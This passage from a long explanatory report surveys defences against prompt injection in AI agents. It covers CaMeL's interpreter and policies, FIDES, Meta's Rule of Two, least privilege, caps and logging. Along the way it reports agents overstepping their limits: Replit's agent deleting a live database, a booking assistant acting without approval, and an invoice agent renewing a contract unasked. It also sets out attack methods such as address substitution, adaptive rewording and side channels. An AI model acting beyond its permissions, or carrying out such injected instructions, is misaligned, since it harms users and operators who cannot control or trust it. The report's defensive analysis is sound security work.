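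The success rate per attempt helps estimate what an attack costs. If each of the swarm's queries cost a dollar, including the computing for the attacking agents, a success against Gemini 4 Argon would have cost $700 to $900 on average. Google DeepMind (2025) said that the purpose of hardening is to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex", and that no model is completely immune. If an agent can reach something valuable, its operator also needs the success rate per scenario, measured with as many attempts as a determined attacker could afford.

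## CaMeL: putting the security decision in code

Hardening made Gemini 4 Argon harder to fool, but the swarm still succeeded in a third of its scenarios. Another approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to use ordinary code to limit what a fooled model can do. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

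CaMeL protects an honest user from strangers whose text her agent reads, but it treats every user request as legitimate, so it does not protect an operator from a hostile user.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a design from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) that divides the work between two language models. The privileged model can use tools but reads only the user's request. The quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages but has no tools. When the task requires something from an email, the quarantined model extracts it and ordinary software stores it under a name. The privileged model can then use that name to specify what to do with the value without seeing it.

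This keeps hidden instructions away from the model that chooses the actions, but an attacker's text can still fool the quarantined model. Debenedetti and colleagues found this gap, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If the privileged model asks for Bob's email address, the attacker can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the agent will send Bob's message there.

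To close the gap, CaMeL has the privileged model write its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program step by step and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.

Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that examines the call's arguments and their labels to determine whether the call goes ahead. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending CaMeL, describes the policy as a Python function. CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't grant permission by themselves.

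### Sending Bob his document

In the CaMeL paper's main example, a user asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. She adds that his address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the privileged model might write this program:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
name = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
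document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

If nobody has tampered with the notes, the program runs as follows.

1. The interpreter fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted, because other people can write in them.
2. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a document name. The interpreter labels both as derived from the notes.
3. The interpreter fetches the document and records who may read it.
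4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the policy. Suppose the policy allows only recipients on the user's list of trusted addresses. Bob is on the list, so the email goes out. If he were not, the interpreter could ask the user to approve the address.

Suppose an attacker has written something in the notes that gives him full control over the quarantined model's answers. The privileged model never reads the notes, so it still writes the same program.

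| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Forwarding the user's whole mailbox | Nothing, because the quarantined model has no tools and the program has no such step |
| Substituting his own address for Bob's | The policy refuses the email or the interpreter asks the user |
| Substituting a salary list for Bob's document | The policy stops the email only if it checks whether Bob may read the list |
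| Substituting an outdated version of the document | Bob receives the wrong version |

Without the labels and the policy, the attacker would have received the document in the second case. Even with them, if the interpreter prompts the user, she has to notice that the address isn't Bob's. She may not, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands.

### What the guarantee covers

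*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, where the agent's tool calls follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policy on every call. If the policy is empty, only the first part remains, and the attacker in the example could have the document sent to his own address.

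The plan may contain branches. If a user asks her agent to accept an invitation when she is free and decline it otherwise, the program contains both calls. A forged calendar entry can determine which one runs, but it cannot add a third call.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how cleverly the attacker writes. A swarm that sent thousands of queries to the quarantined model would at best gain complete control over the values that model returns.

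Those values can still do harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the user's schedule to her boss. Someone who can write in her calendar can change the text of that email, but not its recipient. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a fully compromised model behind strict rules in code still did something unauthorised in 23 percent of episodes. None of these actions was severe, and the average harm was 0.69 on a scale of 10. The rules let through false or malicious content in permitted actions, such as an untrue report or an email with a phishing link.

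*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists further limits of CaMeL that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. The design does not try to stop attacks that only produce misleading text, such as a false summary. The false login request in bunq's app would be an attack of this kind. Information can also leak through side channels, which are observable effects of running the program. For example, if an attacker can make the program stop with an error only when a secret has a certain value, anyone who sees it stop learns something about the secret. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two working side channels against their own system.

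The guarantee also doesn't cover the privileged model's mistakes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can misread the user's intentions even when all the data is trustworthy. The interpreter will run a mistaken program as long as the policy permits each call.

### The user is assumed to be honest

The user's request determines the whole program, so CaMeL has to assume that the user is entitled to what they ask for. Suppose the online shop rebuilt its support agent on CaMeL. A customer whose parcel arrived writes that order 4417 is missing and asks for his money back. The privileged model writes a program that refunds order 4417. The order number came from the user, so the interpreter labels it as trusted, and the shop loses the money even though CaMeL worked as designed.

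Costa and colleagues' related design also treats user messages as trusted, as does *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of ten defences. This assumption can fail even when the user is honest. If an attacker tricks her into pasting his text into her request, the text gets the trusted label.

CaMeL therefore suits an assistant like Copilot, which takes questions from an employee and reads email from strangers. It would not have stopped the people who talked Freysa or Claudius into giving things away, or the thieves who asked Meta's assistant for reset links.

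The shop could label the customer's message as untrusted, but then the privileged model could not read it, so the shop's programmers would have to write the program themselves. The quarantined model might pick an order number and a type of complaint, and fixed code would do the rest. This resembles the action selector pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which the model only translates a request into one of a few predefined actions. They recommend it for customer service, together with context minimisation, in which software removes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a database query. In their example, a customer tries to talk a chatbot into a large discount on a car. If the chatbot writes its quote without seeing his message, his arguments cannot affect the price.

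CaMeL's policies can still enforce the shop's limits on refunds, but an ordinary agent whose refund tool enforced the same limits would be just as safe from this customer.

### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide which recipients, amounts and documents each tool may accept. In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper says it does not solve prompt injection and lists writing and maintaining policies among its limitations. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission system hard to understand, so he is nervous about asking ordinary users to write security rules. The rules have to be strict enough to stop attacks but not so strict that they bring back approval fatigue.

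Small errors in a rule can let forbidden tool calls through. Aljumaily and colleagues tested four sets of rules against 33 variants of such calls, which used tricks such as adding an extra address to a list of recipients. A simple list of permitted tools let 27 through, naive checks on the arguments let 18 through, and more careful checks let six through. Rules that tied permission to the user's particular task let one through.

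Having the agent's own model write the rules for each request would be convenient. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested three defences that do this, along with CaMeL and their own design, CapLite. They ran AgentDojo on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small by current standards (1.7 to 12 billion parameters).

| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per task |
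|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of permitted tool calls | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan that code checks against the request | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

The rules that the models wrote let attacks through on 11 or more of the 15 models, depending on the defence. In CaMeL, the model writes the program but people write the policy, so a mistake in the program usually makes the task fail, which is safer than letting an attack through. Seventeen of the 20 successful attacks on CaMeL occurred on one small model. An attack can succeed without breaking the interpreter if the policy permits the call it needs, which may be what happened here.

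CaMeL often did nothing because the model never produced a program that would run. This happened in more than 15 percent of episodes on eight models, and in 68 percent on one of them, Granite-4.2-8B. CaMeL lets the model repair a faulty program up to ten times, and each repair uses more tokens.

Xu and colleagues were testing rivals to their own design, and small models write worse programs than the models CaMeL was designed for. CapLite also has a drawback that the attack count doesn't measure. It allows an action only if the user's request states every value that determines whom or what the action affects. Bob's address appears only in the notes, so CapLite would have to ask the user about it. In the tests nobody answered such questions, and those tasks counted as failures.

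### FIDES and the simpler patterns

Microsoft's FIDES also labels data, but its planning model works step by step like an ordinary agent. One label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and another records who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If Anna and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

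Once the planning model has read untrusted text, FIDES refuses any consequential tool call that its policy reserves for trusted contexts. To keep such calls available, the software hides untrusted results in variables, and a quarantined model can answer questions about them in a restricted form, such as yes or no. The planner gains flexibility, but it still cannot read an untrusted text freely and then make such calls.

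Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in AgentDojo, and that practical attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 16 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's o1 model.

CaMeL is also an example of one of the six patterns in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' catalogue. All six follow the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger a consequential action after an agent reads it.

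| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any task that depends on what an action returned |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Changing the plan in response to the data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Comparing or combining the documents' full text |
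| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles data that it cannot see | Planning that depends on the content |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Steps that nobody could foresee when the model wrote the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Details in the message that the reply might need |

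### The cost in usefulness

In the CaMeL paper's own test on AgentDojo, the agent completed 77 percent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues report that the test used OpenAI's o3 model under attack, and that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Later tests found larger losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov, who also worked on CaMeL, compared five models on 112 professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss may therefore shrink as models improve, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

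*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 17.5 percent of newly generated cases with no defence and in 2.5 percent with CaMeL. But the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks with CaMeL. With PromptArmor, a filter that screens text before the agent reads it, attacks succeeded in 7.5 percent of cases and the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that the test had only about 40 cases. If so, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against the filter, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone might well choose the filter on these figures, but it offers no guarantee against an attacker who writes something new.

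Much of CaMeL's disadvantage arises because the privileged model has to write the program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result and work out its structure. CaMeL's privileged model can't, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a full specification of each tool's output to its description. An operator needs to do this only once for each tool.

CaMeL has more difficulty with requests where the tool calls depend on the data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data is. Sending Bob his document is close to this, since the calls are always the same and only the values differ. "Do everything on my to-do list" is not data-independent, because the agent needs different tools depending on what the list contains. CaMeL can't let the list determine new actions without giving up its guarantee.

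Such requests are also the most dangerous for an undefended agent. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. A standard attack on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the user let the content determine the action, and 64 and 43 percent of the time for the two more precise kinds of request. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on open-ended tasks and found that nearly all those with almost perfect scores on earlier tests struggled. Users delegate such tasks to avoid specifying them in detail, so a design that works best with precise requests loses some of the benefit of an agent.

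Running the extra model also takes time and money. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters. For 17 tasks that involved operating a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model charges of $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES, excluding the cost of a model the researchers ran on their own machines.

### Attackers who adapt to the policy

CaMeL's results on AgentDojo's standard attacks warrant the same caution as results from any fixed list of attacks. Ma and colleagues had a language model revise each attack over six rounds, telling it only how often its earlier versions had worked. The revised attacks succeeded 28 percent of the time against PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models.

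The result fits the design, because new wording can defeat a filter that judges text but doesn't change the label that records where an address came from. Ma and colleagues add that the policies must be correct. Six rounds is also a small number compared with the swarm's 320 queries per scenario.

A second adaptive evaluation, which Narisetty and colleagues published in June 2026, tested Progent rather than CaMeL. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. The team then disguised the malicious action as a routine step to persuade the model that writes Progent's permissions to allow it, but this attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. The disguise may have made the attack less persuasive to the agent itself, so the low rate could be due to a weak attack rather than a strong defence. The team works for LaunchSafe,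 which is building its own tools on the same principle, but it describes the result as preliminary evidence from one defence and one kind of attack.

An attacker who understood a CaMeL policy would presumably stop trying new wordings and look for harm he could do with permitted calls, such as getting a false figure into a report. Neither evaluation measured how much harm this could do.

### Agents that call other agents

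CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, but companies increasingly use a central agent that assigns work to specialised ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can be unsafe even if every agent runs CaMeL. The central agent correctly treats text from a database as untrusted. But if it includes that text in a message to the agent that sends email, the email agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so a stranger's words can help determine the program it runs.

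On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL independently. All the remaining successes came through this gap. Passing instructions and data separately between agents, with the labels still attached to the data, closed the gap, and no attack succeeded. None of these tests used security policies, so control-flow integrity alone was enough to stop this benchmark's attacks. Stopping attacks that altered the values in permitted calls would also have required a policy.

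### Commercial use

It is unclear whether any company runs CaMeL's interpreter in a product. CaMeL's clearest commercial influence is on Google's Chrome browser, whose agent can browse websites for the user. Google says CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern partly inspired its User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks the agent's proposed actions. According to Google, the critic receives only metadata about an action and vetoes it if it doesn't fit the user's goal. Google also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task.

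Chrome's critic, like CaMeL, is kept separate from untrusted web content, so a hidden instruction on a page cannot reach it directly. But the model that plans the agent's actions still reads the page, and the critic is a language model that may misjudge an action that looks plausible. Chrome's design is therefore more flexible than CaMeL but does not provide the same guarantee.

Narisetty and colleagues also mention a "deployed form" of FIDES, without naming a product. They warn that it treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A fail-safe system would treat unlabelled data as untrusted.

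## What the cases share, and how damage is limited

CaMeL guards against text that strangers write, which caused only one of the five failures in this table. In the other four, users deceived the agent or it made a mistake on its own.

| Case | Cause | Exposed tool | Missing check | What limited the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recovery assistant | Thieves posing as account owners | Password resets | Whether the email address belonged to the owner | A second factor on some accounts, and Meta switching the tool off |
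| Freysa | Players who paid for each message | Transfer of the prize fund | Any rule in code about when the fund could move | The size of the fund |
| The newsroom's vending machine | Customers with invented rules and documents | Prices | A minimum price in the checkout software | The small stock and budget |
| EchoLeak in Copilot | An outsider's email | Images in answers, loaded through Teams | Where an approved site would forward a request | Researchers found the flaw, apparently before any criminal did |
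| Replit | The agent's own mistake | Write access to the live database | Separation of test and live data | The data could still be recovered |

The losses stopped because Freysa and the vending machine had little left to give away and Microsoft was lucky in who found the flaw, not because any of the models changed its behavior.

### Three causes and three remedies

The Instagram thieves, Freysa's players and the reporters were all users, and the agents existed to take requests from users. The operators could not have kept these people's text away from the model without giving up the service, but they could have had software decide whether each person was entitled to the action they requested. That decision belongs in the tool's code, which can send reset links only to the registered address or enforce a minimum price at the checkout. Freysa is an exception, since its developers wanted persuasion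 to be enough.

Authorization of this kind would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to access the files. Her company needed a limit on what could happen after Copilot read a stranger's email, such as a ban on loading images from addresses the model had written.

Replit's agent had permission to write to the database, and nobody had fed it hostile text. Lemkin got his records back because the deletion could be undone. A victim of EchoLeak could not have undone the harm, because a company cannot take back a secret once someone else has read it.

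One incident can need two of these remedies, one for each party affected. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user in Australia. Without his approval, it booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. This was an error from the user's point of view, and an undo function would have helped him. Although nobody meant any harm, the assistant behaved like a hostile user towards the gym, whose booking system should not have let one customer's software change another customer's place in the queue.

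### Least privilege

Much of the relevant engineering is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) collected eight design principles for shared computers, and three of them bear directly on agents. One of these, least privilege, means that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. This limits the worst possible damage, whether the cause is a thief, a hidden instruction or a mistake, because nothing can be done beyond what those permissions allow.

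The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, gives examples of permissions that are too broad. In one, a calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In another, a company gives an agent that installs software updates permission to write anywhere on its computers. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider doesn't have permission to delete them.

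Permissions also grow without anyone deciding to expand them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a connector to another service that can only read data may gain the ability to write it after an update. It advises keeping the new function off until its owner has reviewed it. OpenAI also recommends credentials that work for only one task and one resource and expire quickly, so that stolen ones soon become useless.

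A list of permitted tools isn't enough if nobody knows what the tools do. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as writing a file but also reports each use and the size of the file to a metrics service. For a company with secret source code, that could be a leak. Two well-described tools can also do harm together, even when each step is permissible by itself. In a test with Claude 4.5 Haiku, the agent copied a configuration file containing a private key into a new project and then, as asked, published the project on GitHub.

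Adam and colleagues propose having a program analyse each tool's code and list every effect it could have, such as writing files or contacting the network. The analysis alone would block too much, because it has to treat any tool that can write a file as if it might write any file. Small sandboxes inside the tool therefore check the actual file or address at the moment of use. The team has tried this on one real tool server so far, and somebody must still supply a correct policy.

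The main drawback of least privilege is the work of setting those policies. Somebody has to decide what each task requires and update that decision when the task changes. If the limits are too tight, people get around them. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off a sandbox that blocks network access as soon as it gets in their way, and OpenAI warns that employees turn to unsupervised tools when controls are awkward.

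### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

Complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, requires a system to check every access to every object. A system violates it when one route to an action has a check and another has none. Meta said the Instagram thefts happened this way, through a code path that did not verify the email address. The same failure occurred at PocketOS, where the hosting company's grace period applied to deletions made through its website but not through its programming interface.

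Outdated permission checks can cause the same problem. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a support agent checks its permissions when it starts and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can use the agent to call account functions that should have required a new check on every request.

A programmer who guards each route to an action separately may miss one. OpenAI advises putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. If the payment service itself enforces the refund limit, the limit applies to the agent, the web form and a script that bypasses both. However, checking every call takes time, and no refunds can be issued when the component that does the checking is down.

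A system with fail-safe defaults, in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, refuses access unless something explicitly grants it. This limits the damage from an oversight. If the shop forgets an entry in a list of what the agent may do, an honest customer is turned away and complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions lets through an attacker, who won't report it. Similarly, David C is wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways.

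The six agencies also want systems configured so that an agent stops and passes the case to a person when it is uncertain. This safeguard is weaker if the model has to notice the uncertainty itself. Rabanser and colleagues' GAIA results give little reason to expect that it will, and a manipulated model may not register any uncertainty. A better safeguard is for the shop's code to check whether the courier has recorded the parcel as lost and, if not, send the case to an employee, however confident the model is. Honest customers then have to wait whenever the courier's records are late.

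### Privileges that follow the author of the text

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. A company would not give a random outsider access to its internal tools, so it should not give that access to a model reading an outsider's email.

This rule limits the harm from hostile content. Under it, Copilot would have lost access to the company's files once Aim's email entered its context, so there would have been nothing to steal. But Copilot also could not have given the employee an answer that drew on both the email and the files, which she may well have wanted.

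Applied strictly, the rule also means that the online shop's agent should not be able to pay a refund once it has read a customer's message, because the customer has no right to pay himself one. The shop therefore needs a separate program with its own authority, which receives the order number and decides based on the courier's record. The agent can then request a refund but not grant it. Hardy's compiler needed the same division between the user's authority and its own.

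The software must also identify who wrote each piece of text. If an employee pastes a stranger's paragraph into an internal document, the rule gives the stranger an employee's privileges.

### Meta's Rule of Two and its critics

Meta published its Rule of Two in October 2025 to limit the most serious consequences of prompt injection. The rule allows an agent at most two of three things in a single session: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to cause outside effects. It is easier for developers to apply because it concerns the agent as a whole rather than each piece of text.

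Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes several hypothetical agents. A travel assistant reads the open web and has access to its user's private details, so Meta restricts what it can do. A person must confirm every booking and payment, and the assistant may visit only addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it composed itself. The restriction on addresses would have blocked the image in EchoLeak, whose address contained the stolen data. For a coding agent that changes production systems, Meta instead restricts the input, using a filter that admits only text from known authors. An agent's restrictions may also change during a session. It can first read the web and then open internal files once its outside communication has been permanently cut off.

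The rule is less strict than its name suggests, because an agent may have all three properties if a person approves its actions or if the operator has "another reliable means of validation". Meta's recovery assistant seems to have needed that exception, because it took requests from strangers, had access to the account system and could trigger password resets. Comparing email addresses was supposed to provide the validation, but it did not work. The rule can show that such an agent needs validation, but it cannot ensure that the validation works.

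Critics have objected to both the pairs and the exception for human confirmation. Willison objected that Meta's diagram, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every combination of two properties "Safe". Evoke Security (2025), which offers its own security advice, complains that human confirmation shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports this complaint. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval is poorly suited to background tasks.

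Meta also says the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes. Replit's agent could change a sensitive system but had no attacker's text to read, so it arguably satisfied the rule when it deleted the database.

### Caps on amount and rate

Of these principles, only a cap limits repetition. Even if an agent has the right permissions and its code makes the right checks, some false claims may get through because nobody can verify them. The operator can still limit the loss from each one and how many the agent can grant before a person looks.

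OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. A hypothetical refund agent, with made-up figures, shows how to calculate it.

- The payment software refunds each order at most once, and never for more than the customer paid.
- The orders that qualify for a refund during one week are worth $600,000 in total.
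- A bookkeeper compares refunds with the courier's and warehouse's records once a week, so a fraud can run for seven days before anyone notices.
- The agent may refund at most $50 at a time, $100 per customer in any 30 days, and $2,000 in any 24 hours for all customers together. Claims above a cap go to an employee.

Without the three caps, the greatest possible loss before detection is $600,000, which the shop would lose if the agent refunded every order. With them, thieves who control n accounts can take in T days, for T up to 30, no more than

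L = min($100 × n, $2,000 × T)

A single thief gets at most $100. With 140 accounts or more, the thieves reach the daily cap every day and get $14,000 in the week. The cap of $50 per refund does not appear in the formula, because thieves can ask for another refund. It limits the loss from one mistake and forces the thieves to succeed 280 times to get $14,000.

The expected loss differs from the greatest possible loss. Suppose the thieves have 350 accounts with two orders on each, and make one false claim per order, at a rate of 100 a day. Their orders average $80 without caps, but with caps they buy goods for exactly $50 so that no employee sees the claim.

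| Share of false claims that succeed | Loss in seven days without caps | Loss in seven days with caps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $280 | $175 |
| 10% | $5,600 | $3,500 |
| 100% | $56,000 | $14,000 |
| Greatest possible loss, whatever the model does | $600,000 | $14,000 |

The model determines the success rate in the first column, and therefore the losses in the first three rows. It doesn't affect the last row, which depends on the value of the orders, the caps and the time until detection. As long as few attacks succeed, the caps save the shop very little money. They matter when somebody finds a wording that works every time, or when a faulty update makes the agent refund everybody.

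Detection time matters as much as the daily cap, because the most the shop can lose is the cap multiplied by the number of days it takes to notice the theft. If it took 44 days, as Meta did, it could lose $88,000. The shop can shorten this time by having its software alert an employee whenever refunds reach the cap. Patient thieves would then stay just below the cap, so the shop still needs the weekly comparison.

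The calculation holds only if the software counts correctly. The payment service must keep totals across conversations and reserve the money in the same step as it checks the total. Otherwise, when two requests arrive together, it may check both against the same remaining $50 and pay both. The caps must also cover everything that has a price, because a thief who has used up his refunds may ask for a voucher or a replacement, just as the generosity in Anthropic's office shop moved from discounts to refunds. The bound doesn't include whatever he can get from the employee who handles the larger claims.

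Caps make honest customers wait when too many need refunds on the same day. If the courier loses a van with 60 parcels worth $50 each, the agent can refund 40 customers and the other 20 have to wait. A hostile user can cause the same delay by using up the day's allowance.

A spending cap also doesn't restrict what the money is for, so it must be combined with limits on the kinds of action an agent can take. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, but the agent would be signing a contract on the company's behalf, which nobody asked it to do.

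### Actions that someone can undo

Reversibility limits how long harm lasts, even when no permission or cap would have caught the error. An operator can keep copies, as Grigorev now does every night, or delay an action so that a mistake can be cancelled before it takes effect. The shop, for example, could hold each refund for a day before sending the money.

*LogAct*, by Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), proposes that an agent write each intended action to a shared log, so that other components can stop the action before it runs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), describes a way to recover from failures using a log of what the agent did. Developers can add this to many existing agents without rewriting them.

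Undoing an action can cost money. WSO2, the software company where several members of Perera's team work, points out that cancelling a flight usually involves a fee, which the system does not yet take into account. It also acknowledges that the system cannot detect semantic failures, where an action runs without an error but was the wrong thing to do, so somebody else has to notice these before they can be undone. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, describe repairing harm after prevention has failed as a neglected problem, and most work on hardened models does look only at whether an attack succeeded.

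*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), sorts uses of agents into four levels of risk, largely by whether people can repair the harm. Health care and critical infrastructure are at the highest level because failures there may be irreversible. Managing financial accounts is one level lower, with harm described as "significant but recoverable". That description seems too general, because a shop can often recover a mistaken payment to a known customer by charging him again, whereas Freysa's operators had no such way to get their cryptocurrency back. Classifying each action by what it takes to reverse it would be more useful.

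Some actions cannot be undone. OpenAI notes that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, but the disclosure cannot always be reversed. For such actions, an operator has to rely on limits that apply before the agent acts.

### Logging and detection

Although a log can't prevent damage by itself, it shortens the time until someone notices. In the refund example, that time is one of the two numbers that determine the maximum loss.

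David C expects an attacker to need several tries, so an operator who watches for failed tool calls may catch him before he succeeds. The test results support this for hostile users. At a success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker fails about 199 times for each success. Many of those failures are refusals rather than failed tool calls, so the operator also has to log the model's input and output. Monitoring is less promising against hidden content, because an attacker who can buy the same assistant can practise on his own copy, and his victim may see only the attempt that works.

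The log also has to show on whose behalf the agent acted. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker uses a company's purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. Every entry names a trusted agent, so the log looks normal and the company notices late. OpenAI's minimum list therefore includes the person who started the task, the agent, the action and its destination, any approvals, and what actually changed. The agencies add that agents should have no write access to the logs and that a person should review any request to delete them. Under that review rule, the insider who wanted the firewall logs cleaned up would have needed a colleague to approve the request.

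Such logs are expensive to keep and tedious to read. Agents produce long chains of reasoning and repeat much of their context at every step, so the records grow quickly and contain little that matters. They also contain customers' messages and other private data, which the operator must protect. OpenAI suggests keeping references and decisions and removing sensitive content where possible, but this gives investigators less evidence.

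Detection is useful only if somebody can act on it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists live monitoring and alerts together with ways to interrupt or halt an agent. OpenAI explains that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A credential that the agent has already passed to another service may still work after the agent stops, and revoking the credential does not stop work already under way. Meta says it did both on the day it discovered the Instagram thefts.

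### When not to deploy

All these measures leave some risk, and David C warns about systems that cannot tolerate it. In the refund example, a shopkeeper can apply that warning by asking whether the shop could survive losing $14,000 in a week, regardless of how well the model did in attack tests. If it could not, the shop should lower the daily cap. If its ordinary refunds no longer fit under the lower cap, it should leave refunds to employees.

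Governments have gone further. When CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the six agencies' guidance on agents on 1 May, it named privilege escalation, unexpected behaviour and gaps in accountability among the new risks. The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

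The agencies probably mean this restriction as a rule for the present. The same document describes human approval for high-impact actions at length, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for them, and it recommends starting with low-risk tasks and extending an agent's access in stages. Taken literally, the restriction would rule out much of what companies already sell, since Copilot reads confidential mail and a tool that decides who gets into an account is not low-risk. The agencies set no threshold and leave organisations to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. OpenAI, which sells agents, also advises starting with narrow access but puts more emphasis on widening it as evidence accumulates.

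The case for keeping AI agents out is strongest where software controls physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published with Australian, Canadian and other partners on 3 December 2025, covers the computers that run equipment such as power plants and waterworks. The dangers it lists include models of an industrial process that drift until they no longer match the plant, and the bypassing of safety procedures.

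Most of the measures that protect the shop work poorly at the plant. A daily cap helps only if the first few failures are tolerable, but opening the wrong valve once may injure somebody, and nobody can reverse an explosion. Refusing to act may also be dangerous, because a pump that stops can do as much harm as one that runs too long. Whatever brings the plant to a safe state therefore has to work without the model, just as the railway signal turns red without anyone's judgement. A language model might still summarise maintenance reports, as long as a qualified person checks anything it writes before it can reach the controls.

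For routine work, the six agencies also recommend considering whether a simpler solution would do, or whether the task is worth keeping. If the online shop's policy is to refund every parcel the courier records as lost, an ordinary program can read the courier's record and refund the customer before he writes to anyone.
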